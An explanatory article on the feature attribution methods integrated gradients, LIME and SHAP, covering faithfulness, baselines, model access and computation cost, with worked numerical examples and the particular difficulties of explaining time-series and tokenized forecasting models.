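# Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP: choosing, computing and checking feature attributions, and where they fail on time series and other sequences

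## What feature attribution is and when it is faithful

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's output for a given input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Three of the best-known methods are integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rates of change along a path from a reference input to the real one; LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input; and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players.

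People want these scores as evidence. A clinician may want to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs. A developer wants to find the input that caused a wrong prediction, and a US lender that refuses a loan must by law state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses all of these uses. A wrong explanation does harm in each case. For example, it leads the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons and the developer to repair the wrong thing.

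### The model, the input and the scores

Feature attribution treats a model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a score f(x), such as a patient's risk of dying in intensive care. A classifier returns one score per class, so the user picks one class to explain, usually the one the model predicted. Attribution is "post-hoc", meaning that it explains a model after training, without changing it. Some methods need only the model's outputs, while others need access to its internals.

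These explanations are also local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate the difference between global and local methods with a model of outcomes in critical care. A global method gives age one fixed importance for the whole model, whereas a local method scores it separately for each patient, so age might count heavily for one patient and hardly at all for another.

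A time series reaches the model as a grid of T time steps by D variables, where each cell holds the value of one variable at one time step. For example, 24 hourly readings of heart rate, temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation make a grid of 24 × 5 = 120 cells. The attribution is a second grid of the same shape, with one score per cell. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) set up the problem this way in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, and they point out that attributions are harder to interpret visually for time series than for images. People can see which object a heat map covers in a photograph, but they learn very little from seeing a bright patch over hour 14 of a temperature trace. Neighboring cells also tend to carry much the same information, because the values of a series depend on its earlier values, a property called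 autocorrelation.

Scores can be signed or unsigned. A signed score is positive if the cell pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Haufe and colleagues quote an example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. An unsigned score keeps only the size, so it would show how important each of these three features was but not whether it counted for or against the prediction.

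An attribution score can have the right size but the wrong sign, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of manipulating those features. In the part of the experiment that used a linear classifier, the correlation between scores and effects was 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. A language model is very different from a hospital time series, but this result is a reason to check the signs of an attribution as well as its ranking.

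### Faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used, whether or not the model was right to use it. If a fault detector for pumps has learned to react to the jolt that occurs when a technician switches the sensor on, a faithful attribution gives the jolt high scores. An engineer may find that explanation absurd, but it correctly shows a flaw in the model.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how much the two can differ with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation,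 but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. The test also should not compare an attribution with the features an expert thinks *should* matter, because a method has to explain wrong predictions just as well as correct ones. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an attribution is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

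Formal tests, which change the input and measure how the output responds, do not on their own establish whether an attribution is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace these conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original.

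### What the model used, what predicts and what causes

Calling a feature "important" can mean that the model used it to reach this score, that it predicts the outcome in the data, or that it causes the outcome. A faithful attribution shows only what the model used, and much of the trouble with these methods starts when someone reads it as showing what predicts or causes the outcome.

For example, many US hospitals installed the Epic sepsis model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version returned a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes during a patient's stay, and its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. An order is therefore decent evidence that sepsis is coming, but it is useless as a warning to the doctor who placed it.

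In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how much of the model's accuracy remained without such hints. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictions that counted | AUROC |
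|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

Some of the last drop in accuracy comes from having less data early in a stay. A simpler model that did not use doctors' orders also lost accuracy, but less, falling from 0.60 to 0.51. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics input may explain the poor result, but they did not isolate its effect. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she and her colleagues suspect some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

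Suppose a patient's antibiotic order raised the alarm score. A faithful attribution must give the order a large positive value, because the model used it. The order predicts sepsis in the hospital's data but does not cause it, so withholding the drug because of its high attribution would be a serious mistake. The attribution is still correct, and it is useful because it shows that the model relies on a signal it should not use.

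Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found the new version more accurate than the original at all four health systems they studied, including when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognizing sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

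Attribution alone cannot identify which features cause the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) explains that a feature can improve a model's predictions equally whether it causes the outcome, is caused by it, or only shares a cause with it. A method that uses only the trained model cannot distinguish these cases. *FADO* (2026) includes an artificial example of the opposite error, in which a feature gets a low SHAP score although changing it in the world would have a large effect on the outcome.

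A model may also use a feature that doesn't predict the outcome on its own, or ignore one that does. In a minimal example from Haufe and colleagues, the outcome is Y, an unrelated disturbance is X₂, and the only other measurement is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model computes X₁ + X₂, which gives Y exactly. X₂ alone carries no information about Y, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance from X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Similarly, if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a model may still need age to judge whether a blood pressure reading is high for that patient.

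Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give non-zero scores to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues consider this a serious failing, because people read a high score as a sign that the feature is related to the outcome. They even doubt whether the model "uses" X₂ in this case. If the disturbance changes in the real world, X₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. But if someone changes only the value of X₂ and leaves X₁ alone, the output changes. Attribution methods commonly make this second kind of change, and by that standard the score for X₂ is faithful, though it is a poor guide to the disease.

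Conversely, a feature can predict the outcome even though the model does not use it. According to *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), the timing of a laboratory test order predicted patients' survival better than the test result did for 118 of 174 tests. A model that receives only the results cannot use the timing.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which fills in missing values using correlations in the data, gave it a nonzero score because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

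Chen and colleagues think that each version suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model. In their experiment on loan data, the version that ignores features the model does not use pointed to changes that lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. In a test with 1,000 genes, the version that spreads credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40 that mattered. The distinction is sound, but only the version that ignores unused features is faithful in the sense defined above, because credit for a feature the model never received describes the data, not the model.

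### Contributed relative to what?

Even when the question is only about the model, a cell's contribution is defined only relative to a comparison value. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 points for each beat per minute of heart rate, and a patient's heart rate is 90. The reading contributes 9 points compared with a heart rate of 0, 1 point compared with a ward average of 80, and −0.5 points compared with the patient's usual rate of 95. All three figures are correct for the same model.

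The baseline is the input that stands for "no information" in such a comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, or a sample from the training data, as well as references specific to one kind of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Most methods in their survey divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, where x′ is the baseline. Methods also often start from the model's average prediction over the population. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) does this because the scores then account for how far one individual departs from the average.

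Methods that remove features face the same choice. Most models need a number in every cell, so "removing" a cell means replacing its value, and the method needs a rule for choosing the replacement. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) expresses the simplest attribution of this kind as the output for the original input minus the output after altering one part of it. The score may change if the rule for altering that part changes. Sarpong and Commey state that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a set of scores means little without the assumptions behind it.

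### An alarm with two readings

A small example is enough to show what remains open once the comparison is fixed. An alarm watches one variable and computes its score from two readings at successive time steps, x₁ and then x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂²

The readings are 2 and 3, so the alarm score is 2 × 9 = 18. At the baseline of (0, 0), the score is 0. The task is to divide the difference of 18 between the two readings.

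If the formula were x₁ + x₂², the first reading would add 2 and the second would add 9, which together make up the whole score of 11. With the product x₁x₂², changing one reading at a time doesn't give contributions that add up to the score of 18. Setting either reading back to 0 lowers the score from 18 to 0, which suggests that each reading was worth all 18, for a total of 36. Starting with both readings at the baseline of 0 and raising only x₁ to 2, or only x₂ to 3, leaves the score at 0, which makes both contributions zero.

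*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) illustrates the same difficulty in biology with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid measures his share. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it becomes "conceptually impossible" to assign each its amount of a single result. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a related worry about heat maps. They trace the use of heat maps as faithful explanations to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is plainly false for the alarm.

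Attribution methods divide the 18 between the two readings anyway, by adopting a rule for the division. The formula squares the second reading, which is some reason to give the 3 a larger share than the 2. But setting either reading to zero silences the alarm, which is some reason to give them equal shares.

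## Choosing between model-agnostic and model-specific methods

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's outputs for inputs the user chooses, while model-specific methods need something inside the model, such as its gradients or tree structure. A user who can only query the model therefore can't use model-specific methods, however good they are.

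### Outputs, gradients or architecture

The simplest method that needs only outputs is occlusion, which replaces one part of the input and records how much the output changes. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the best-known output-only version of SHAP, replace several parts at a time. They create each altered copy from a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which features to keep and which to replace. They then fit a linear model to the outputs and use its coefficients as scores. These methods work equally well on a neural network, a decision tree or a program on someone else's server.

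Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, or rates of change. Software for training neural networks computes them for every input value in one backward pass through the network, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of input values. Occlusion, by contrast, needs another run for each input value. GradientSHAP makes a similar calculation to integrated gradients, with baselines drawn at random from the data.

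Some methods also depend on how the model is built. TreeSHAP computes SHAP values by following the branches of decision trees. DeepLIFT compares each neural network unit's activity for the real input with its activity for the baseline, then passes the differences back layer by layer. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP need a rule for every type of layer, which can be a practical obstacle. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, a guide to the methods in a widely used software library, warns that its DeepLIFT handles only a small set of non-linear functions and that others need separate support.

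### Where the labels blur

SHAP includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values and gives several ways to approximate them. Kernel SHAP and an older sampling method use only the model's outputs. Other approximations rely on the structure of a particular kind of model. For a linear model with independent features, for example, each score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A report that mentions only "SHAP values" leaves out what access to the model the calculation needed and which approximations it used.

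A method can also be model-specific only in how it computes its values. One version of TreeSHAP replaces removed features with values from a background sample, a set of records from the data. It gives the same results as Kernel SHAP would on that sample with every possible mask, but uses the structure of the trees to compute them much faster.

Integrated gradients is also hard to label. Sarpong and Commey class it as model-specific because it needs gradients, but it works on any differentiable model. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, groups it with LIME and DeepLIFT as "general attribution methods" for neural forecasters. That label is reasonable for someone who works only with neural networks, but it would mislead someone with a decision tree.

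Methods that need different access to the model can give the same attributions. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, labels LIME as model-agnostic but not SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. He also cites a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME for continuous data agree on average if both use the same random noise.

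### Implementation invariance

Two models can return identical outputs for every input despite being very different inside. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, that such models should get identical attributions, a property they called implementation invariance. Training can reach different weights for the same function depending on its starting weights, and they thought it undesirable for an explanation to change with that difference.

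Methods that use only a model's outputs have this property by construction, provided they use the same random masks for both models. Integrated gradients has it too, because a function's gradient doesn't depend on the layers that compute the function. DeepLIFT lacks it because it uses differences between two activity levels instead of gradients, and the chain rule that lets gradients pass correctly from layer to layer doesn't hold for such differences in general.

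An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the effect. Two networks both measure how far a reading x₁ exceeds another reading x₂ plus a margin of 1, and both return 0 if it does not:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

For readings of 3 and 1, both return 1. At a baseline of (0, 0), both return 0.

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores for x₁ and x₂ in g |
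|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

f and g give the same output for every input, but DeepLIFT's attributions differ because g subtracts the margin at an earlier step. In f, the quantity inside the outer maximum rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, both the inner quantity and the output rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT passes on the contributions of 2 and −1 in full.

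Only one version of TreeSHAP always gives the same attributions to trees that compute the same function. The other, called "path-dependent", needs no background sample. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that went that way. Those shares depend on how the tree arranges its splits. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but get different top features from path-dependent TreeSHAP for a substantial part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair, in which the same feature gets scores of opposite sign.

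Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP as implementation invariant without distinguishing its versions, but these examples show that not all of them are. This matters to a lender that must state its reasons for refusing a loan, because the stated reasons could change even if it replaced its model with one that made exactly the same decisions. The version with a background sample avoids this problem.

Implementation invariance is still a modest requirement, since a method that gave every cell a score of zero would meet it. It also applies only to models that give the same output for *every* input, including impossible ones. Two sepsis models could match on every real patient but differ on a chart with a heart rate of 0, and a method that runs the models on such charts may give them different attributions.

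### What each method assumes about the input

A model-agnostic method still relies on assumptions about the input, because it works by changing the input and its user has to choose which changes make sense. Kernel SHAP usually replaces removed features with values drawn without regard to the features it kept, which is called marginal replacement. This assumes that the features are independent of one another, as Lundberg and Lee state.

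Autocorrelation breaks this assumption in a time series. Suppose a patient's temperature is 39.5 °C at 1 p.m. and again at 3 p.m. Replacing the 2 p.m. reading with another patient's 36.6 °C creates a dip that few real charts would contain. This is an off-data input, unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it may have little to do with its predictions for real patients.

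LIME also needs a way to represent a missing part. For text, it can set a word's count to zero, and a text without that word is still an ordinary text. A time series has no natural value that means "missing", and zeros are a common choice. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this choice with ROCKET, a time-series classifier. They trained it on each of 49 two-class datasets, then gave it an all-zero series, which was meant to carry no information. For 42 of the datasets, it predicted one class with more than 95% confidence.

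Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, so its scores depend on how the model responds to blends of the two, which may also be unlike the training data.

The table below compares the methods by these assumptions, the model access they need and the compute they take. "Scores add up" means the scores sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Methods with a background sample use the average output over that sample instead of the baseline output.

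| Method | Access needed | Main assumption about the input | Model calls per explanation | Do scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | The replacement stands for "no information" | One per part, plus one for the original | No |
| LIME | Outputs | Altered copies are meaningful, and a simple model fits them near the input | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Not in general |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | Removed features are independent of kept ones | Number of masks × size of background sample | Yes |
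| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Blends of baseline and input are meaningful | Usually 20–300, forward and backward | Yes, with enough steps |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients | Blends of the input and sampled baselines are meaningful | One per random draw, forward and backward | On average |
| DeepLIFT | Supported layers | The baseline stands for "no information" | One forward and backward pass | Yes |
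| Deep SHAP | Supported layers | Features are independent | One forward and backward pass per background record | Yes, if every layer has a suitable rule |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Trees and their training counts | Branch shares are a fair guide to removed values | None; it reads the trees directly | Yes |
| TreeSHAP with background sample | Trees | Removed features are independent of kept ones | None, but the work grows with the sample | Yes |

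The number of model calls varies greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough for most networks, but used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation model because it was highly non-linear. For LIME, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 altered copies of a handwritten digit to explain its classification, while *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 copies per hospital prediction.

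### What decides the choice for a sequence model

For a recurrent network whose weights are available, integrated gradients is the natural starting point. Fan and colleagues compared methods on recurrent, transformer and hybrid models of hospital records. They estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME and did better in their tests of faithfulness. Their estimates come to about eight seconds per prediction for Kernel SHAP and two for LIME, which is fast enough to investigate a single alarm, though they may be right that both methods are "computationally infeasible" for a whole hospital population. DeepLIFT takes even less computation than integrated gradients, but users have to check that the software supports every operation in the recurrent cell.

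Integrated gradients is useless for boosted trees, because a tree's output stays constant until a value crosses one of its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Boosted trees usually take a time series as a row of lagged columns, such as electricity demand an hour ago and a day ago. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, applied TreeSHAP directly to a boosted-tree forecaster with lags, moving averages and calendar features. TreeSHAP scores each column, so it may split the credit for one past reading between a lag and a moving average.

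Users of TreeSHAP also have to choose between two versions. The path-dependent version needs no extra data, but it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. The other version needs a large background sample to be accurate, and a larger sample makes it slower, but it can explain a transformed output, such as a probability instead of the raw sum of the trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives this ability as a reason for developing it.

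Full access to the model doesn't help much with ROCKET. It runs a series through thousands of random filters, summarizes each filter's response by its maximum and the share of values above zero, and gives these summaries to a linear classifier. The share is calculated from a count, so it changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. The classifier's coefficients show which filters matter, but not which time steps.

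Le Nguyen and Ifrim therefore explain ROCKET from its outputs. They warn that treating every time step as a feature takes too much computation for series longer than about 100 steps. Their method slides a window along the series and treats the inside and outside of the window as two features. An exact SHAP calculation then needs only four outputs per window for each background series, and two of these are the same for every window.

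If a forecaster is available only through an online interface, the user can apply only methods that need nothing but its outputs, and every call takes time or costs money. For a grid of 24 hours by five variables, occluding one cell at a time takes 121 calls, while Kernel SHAP with 2,000 masks and 100 background records takes 200,000. *TimeSAE* (2026) presents another method that needs only queries and applies it to two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and Toto.

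To explain Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon, Widener and colleagues trained boosted trees to imitate its forecasts, checked the imitation's error and applied TreeSHAP to the trees. This takes little compute, but the scores describe the trees rather than Chronos-Bolt. Because of autocorrelation, two models can make similar forecasts while relying on different hours, so the scores may not show which hours Chronos-Bolt relies on.

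Some forecasters accept incomplete inputs, which allows a more direct solution. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) computes SHAP values by hiding stretches of history or whole extra variables, such as the weather, so it needs no background sample. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extends this approach to two more forecasters, dividing the history into four blocks and treating each block and each extra variable as one feature. Three extra variables bring the total to seven features, so covering every combination takes 2⁷ = 128 forecasts. The method uses only the model's outputs, but it is not fully model-agnostic because it fails on models that require complete inputs. It also assumes that the forecasts remain sensible when inputs are missing.

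The original Chronos presents a different obstacle, even for a user who has downloaded all its weights. It adapts a language model, which reads tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary). As Ansari, Stella and colleagues explain in *Chronos* (2024), the model divides each series by its average absolute value, assigns each result to a numbered bin and uses the bin numbers as tokens. By default, the bins cover about −15 to 15 times that average, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025).

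If there are 3,001 bins and electricity demand averages 1,000 megawatts, each bin is 10 megawatts wide, and readings of 1,202 and 1,204 fall into the same one. A tiny change to a reading normally leaves its token unchanged, so the gradient through the bins is zero. Some gradient still reaches the final forecast through the average used for scaling, but it is the same for every positive reading, so it can't show which hours mattered. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of attacks on forecasters, also notes that this binning limits access to gradients.

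A user can still apply integrated gradients to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network turns tokens into, because gradients do reach them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for text, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Adding up the scores within each embedding would give one score per time step. However, the points between zero and a real embedding generally don't correspond to any token, so the model was not trained on them. Methods that use only the model's outputs avoid this problem but need more calls to the model.

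Later versions of Chronos don't use bins. Chronos-Bolt normalizes the series, cuts it into patches of consecutive readings and passes them to the network as real numbers, as *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes. *Chronos-2* (2026) also uses scaled patches, with markers for time and missing values. Gradients can reach the raw readings in both models, so Widener and colleagues could have applied integrated gradients to Chronos-Bolt instead of explaining an imitation.

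## Computing integrated gradients

The gradient at the input seems an obvious source of scores, because it measures how fast the output changes with each feature. But it fails when the output has stopped changing. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so an attribution based on the gradient alone would be 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the entire increase in output. Real classifiers have the same problem. Once a sepsis model's output is close to 100%, another degree of fever barely changes it, even if the fever set off the alarm.

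Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

### The formula

With several features, the method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. All features move together, and α is the fraction of the way they have covered. The score of feature i is

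IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for that feature along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moved.

The alarm from the first section has the formula f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², readings of 2 and 3, and a baseline of (0, 0). Each point on the line from the baseline to the readings is (2α, 3α).

- The gradient for x₁ is x₂² = 9α². Its average along the line is 3, and 2 × 3 = 6.
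- The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 12α². Its average is 4, and 3 × 4 = 12.

The readings therefore get 6 and 12, which add up to the alarm score of 18. This split depends on following a straight line. If x₁ moved first and then x₂, the output would stay at 0 until x₂ moved, and x₂ would get all 18. In the opposite order, x₁ would get all 18.

### The axioms and the dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, which are properties they thought an attribution method should have:

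- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, often called "dummy", gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output.
- Implementation invariance: models with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
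- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of these, while the plain gradient breaks sensitivity. Completeness follows from the chain rule. A small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's gradient times its movement, so adding up all the steps gives the whole change. A feature's score can therefore be read as its share of that change. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a chemistry model's prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

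They also argued that the axioms single out integrated gradients, but both steps of their argument have counterexamples. They claimed that any method with implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy property must add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They cited a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that the theorem assumes higher demand never lowers the cost, so no share is negative, whereas a neural network's output can fall as well as rise. Without that assumption, the axioms also allow paths that overshoot a feature's value and turn back, which the theorem does not cover. Lundstrom and his co-authors repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards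 the input never lowers the output. The remaining methods use paths on which each feature moves in only one direction, or averages over such paths.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that Sundararajan and colleagues' next claim, that only the straight line preserves symmetry, is also false. Symmetry restricts the path only for features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so the path can bend whenever the values differ. For the alarm's readings of 2 and 3, a curved path that Lerma and Lucas constructed would give attributions of about 6.47 and 11.53, which also add up to 18. They admit that their curve is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

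Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced the original claim with four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. One set applies to methods that use a single path on which each feature moves in one direction. It requires symmetry and scores that stay the same when units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These two requirements rule out the curve, because a change of units can make the alarm's readings equal, and symmetry then forces the path to be straight.

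Another set starts from products of powers. Integrated gradients divides the output of such a product among the features in proportion to their exponents. In the alarm's formula, x₁ has an exponent of 1 and x₂ has 2, so they get one third and two thirds of the output of 18. Combined with a continuity condition, this rule determines the scores for every function that a power series can represent. A further set requires scores to be proportional to the features' values if the model depends only on their sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this condition looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining a model.

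The method is therefore unique only for someone who accepts one of these sets. A user who thinks both readings deserve equal credit, because setting either to zero silences the alarm, has no reason to accept a rule based on exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt there is a single best method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity.

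### Adding up the gradients

The integral rarely has a usable exact solution for a real network, so software calculates the gradient at m points along the line and averages the results:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + αₖ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

For the alarm, suppose a user divides the line into four equal steps and takes the midpoint of each, so α is 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The average of α² is then 21/64, or about 0.328, instead of the exact 1/3. The scores are about 5.91 and 11.81, which add up to 17.72, about 0.28 less than the required 18.

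A user can measure this gap without knowing the correct scores. It takes only two more runs of the model, one on the input and one on the baseline. If the gap is too large, the user increases the number of steps and recomputes the scores.

| Rule for choosing points | Number of points | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end of each step | 4 | 8.44 | 16.88 | 7.31 |
| Right end of each step | 50 | 6.18 | 12.36 | 0.54 |
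| Midpoint of each step | 4 | 5.91 | 11.81 | 0.28 |
| Midpoint of each step | 8 | 5.98 | 11.95 | 0.07 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The formula in the original paper uses the gradient at the right end of each step. The alarm's gradients grow along the line, so this overestimates both scores, and it needs 97 steps to be more accurate than four steps with midpoints. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the gap when using right ends but cuts it to a quarter when using midpoints, as long as the function is smooth. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same halving for a variant of the method that follows causal paths.

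The Gauss–Legendre rule uses unevenly spaced points with different weights. With m points it is exact if the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or lower. The alarm's gradients have degree 2, so two points are enough. Feng, Yang and colleagues built a graph neural network entirely from polynomial operations, so that eight points gave the exact integral, apart from rounding (*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, 2026). The network's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five of their datasets. The guarantee does not extend to networks with ReLU, because their gradients jump.

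Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page lists the defaults for this widely used implementation as 50 Gauss–Legendre points and a baseline of zeros. The software reports the approximation error only on request, so a user who accepts every default gets no warning when the error is large.

The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for most networks are meant to bring the sum within 5% of the required total. More recent work shows how much the number depends on the model:

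- In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, four steps accounted for 99.42% of the change in a temperature forecast for Hurricane Laura. The gap with four steps still varied considerably in other tests.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral but 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap shrank more slowly.
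- In *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), 96.4% of the explanations for one network were within 5% with 256 steps, and 99.2% with 512.

The last result shows why users should check the gap for each explanation rather than rely on an average. They also need to look at the gap's absolute size, because when the input and the baseline give almost the same output, even a tiny gap is a large percentage of the difference between the two outputs.

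### Why a small gap is not enough

Individual scores can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel. For example, the function x₁³ − x₂³, with both readings at 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), has exact scores of 1 and −1. A single midpoint gives 0.75 and −0.75, so each score is 25% too small in magnitude, but the gap is zero. A simple precaution is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. *GNN-VIEW* and the study of metal-organic frameworks both included this check.

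It is important to compare the scores themselves, not only their order. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained a language model's uncertainty about its answers with a version of integrated gradients that samples baselines at random. In four test cases, taking more samples barely changed the ranking of the tokens (median correlation 0.995), but the scores changed by about 16%, and their sum missed the required total by more than the allowed tolerance.

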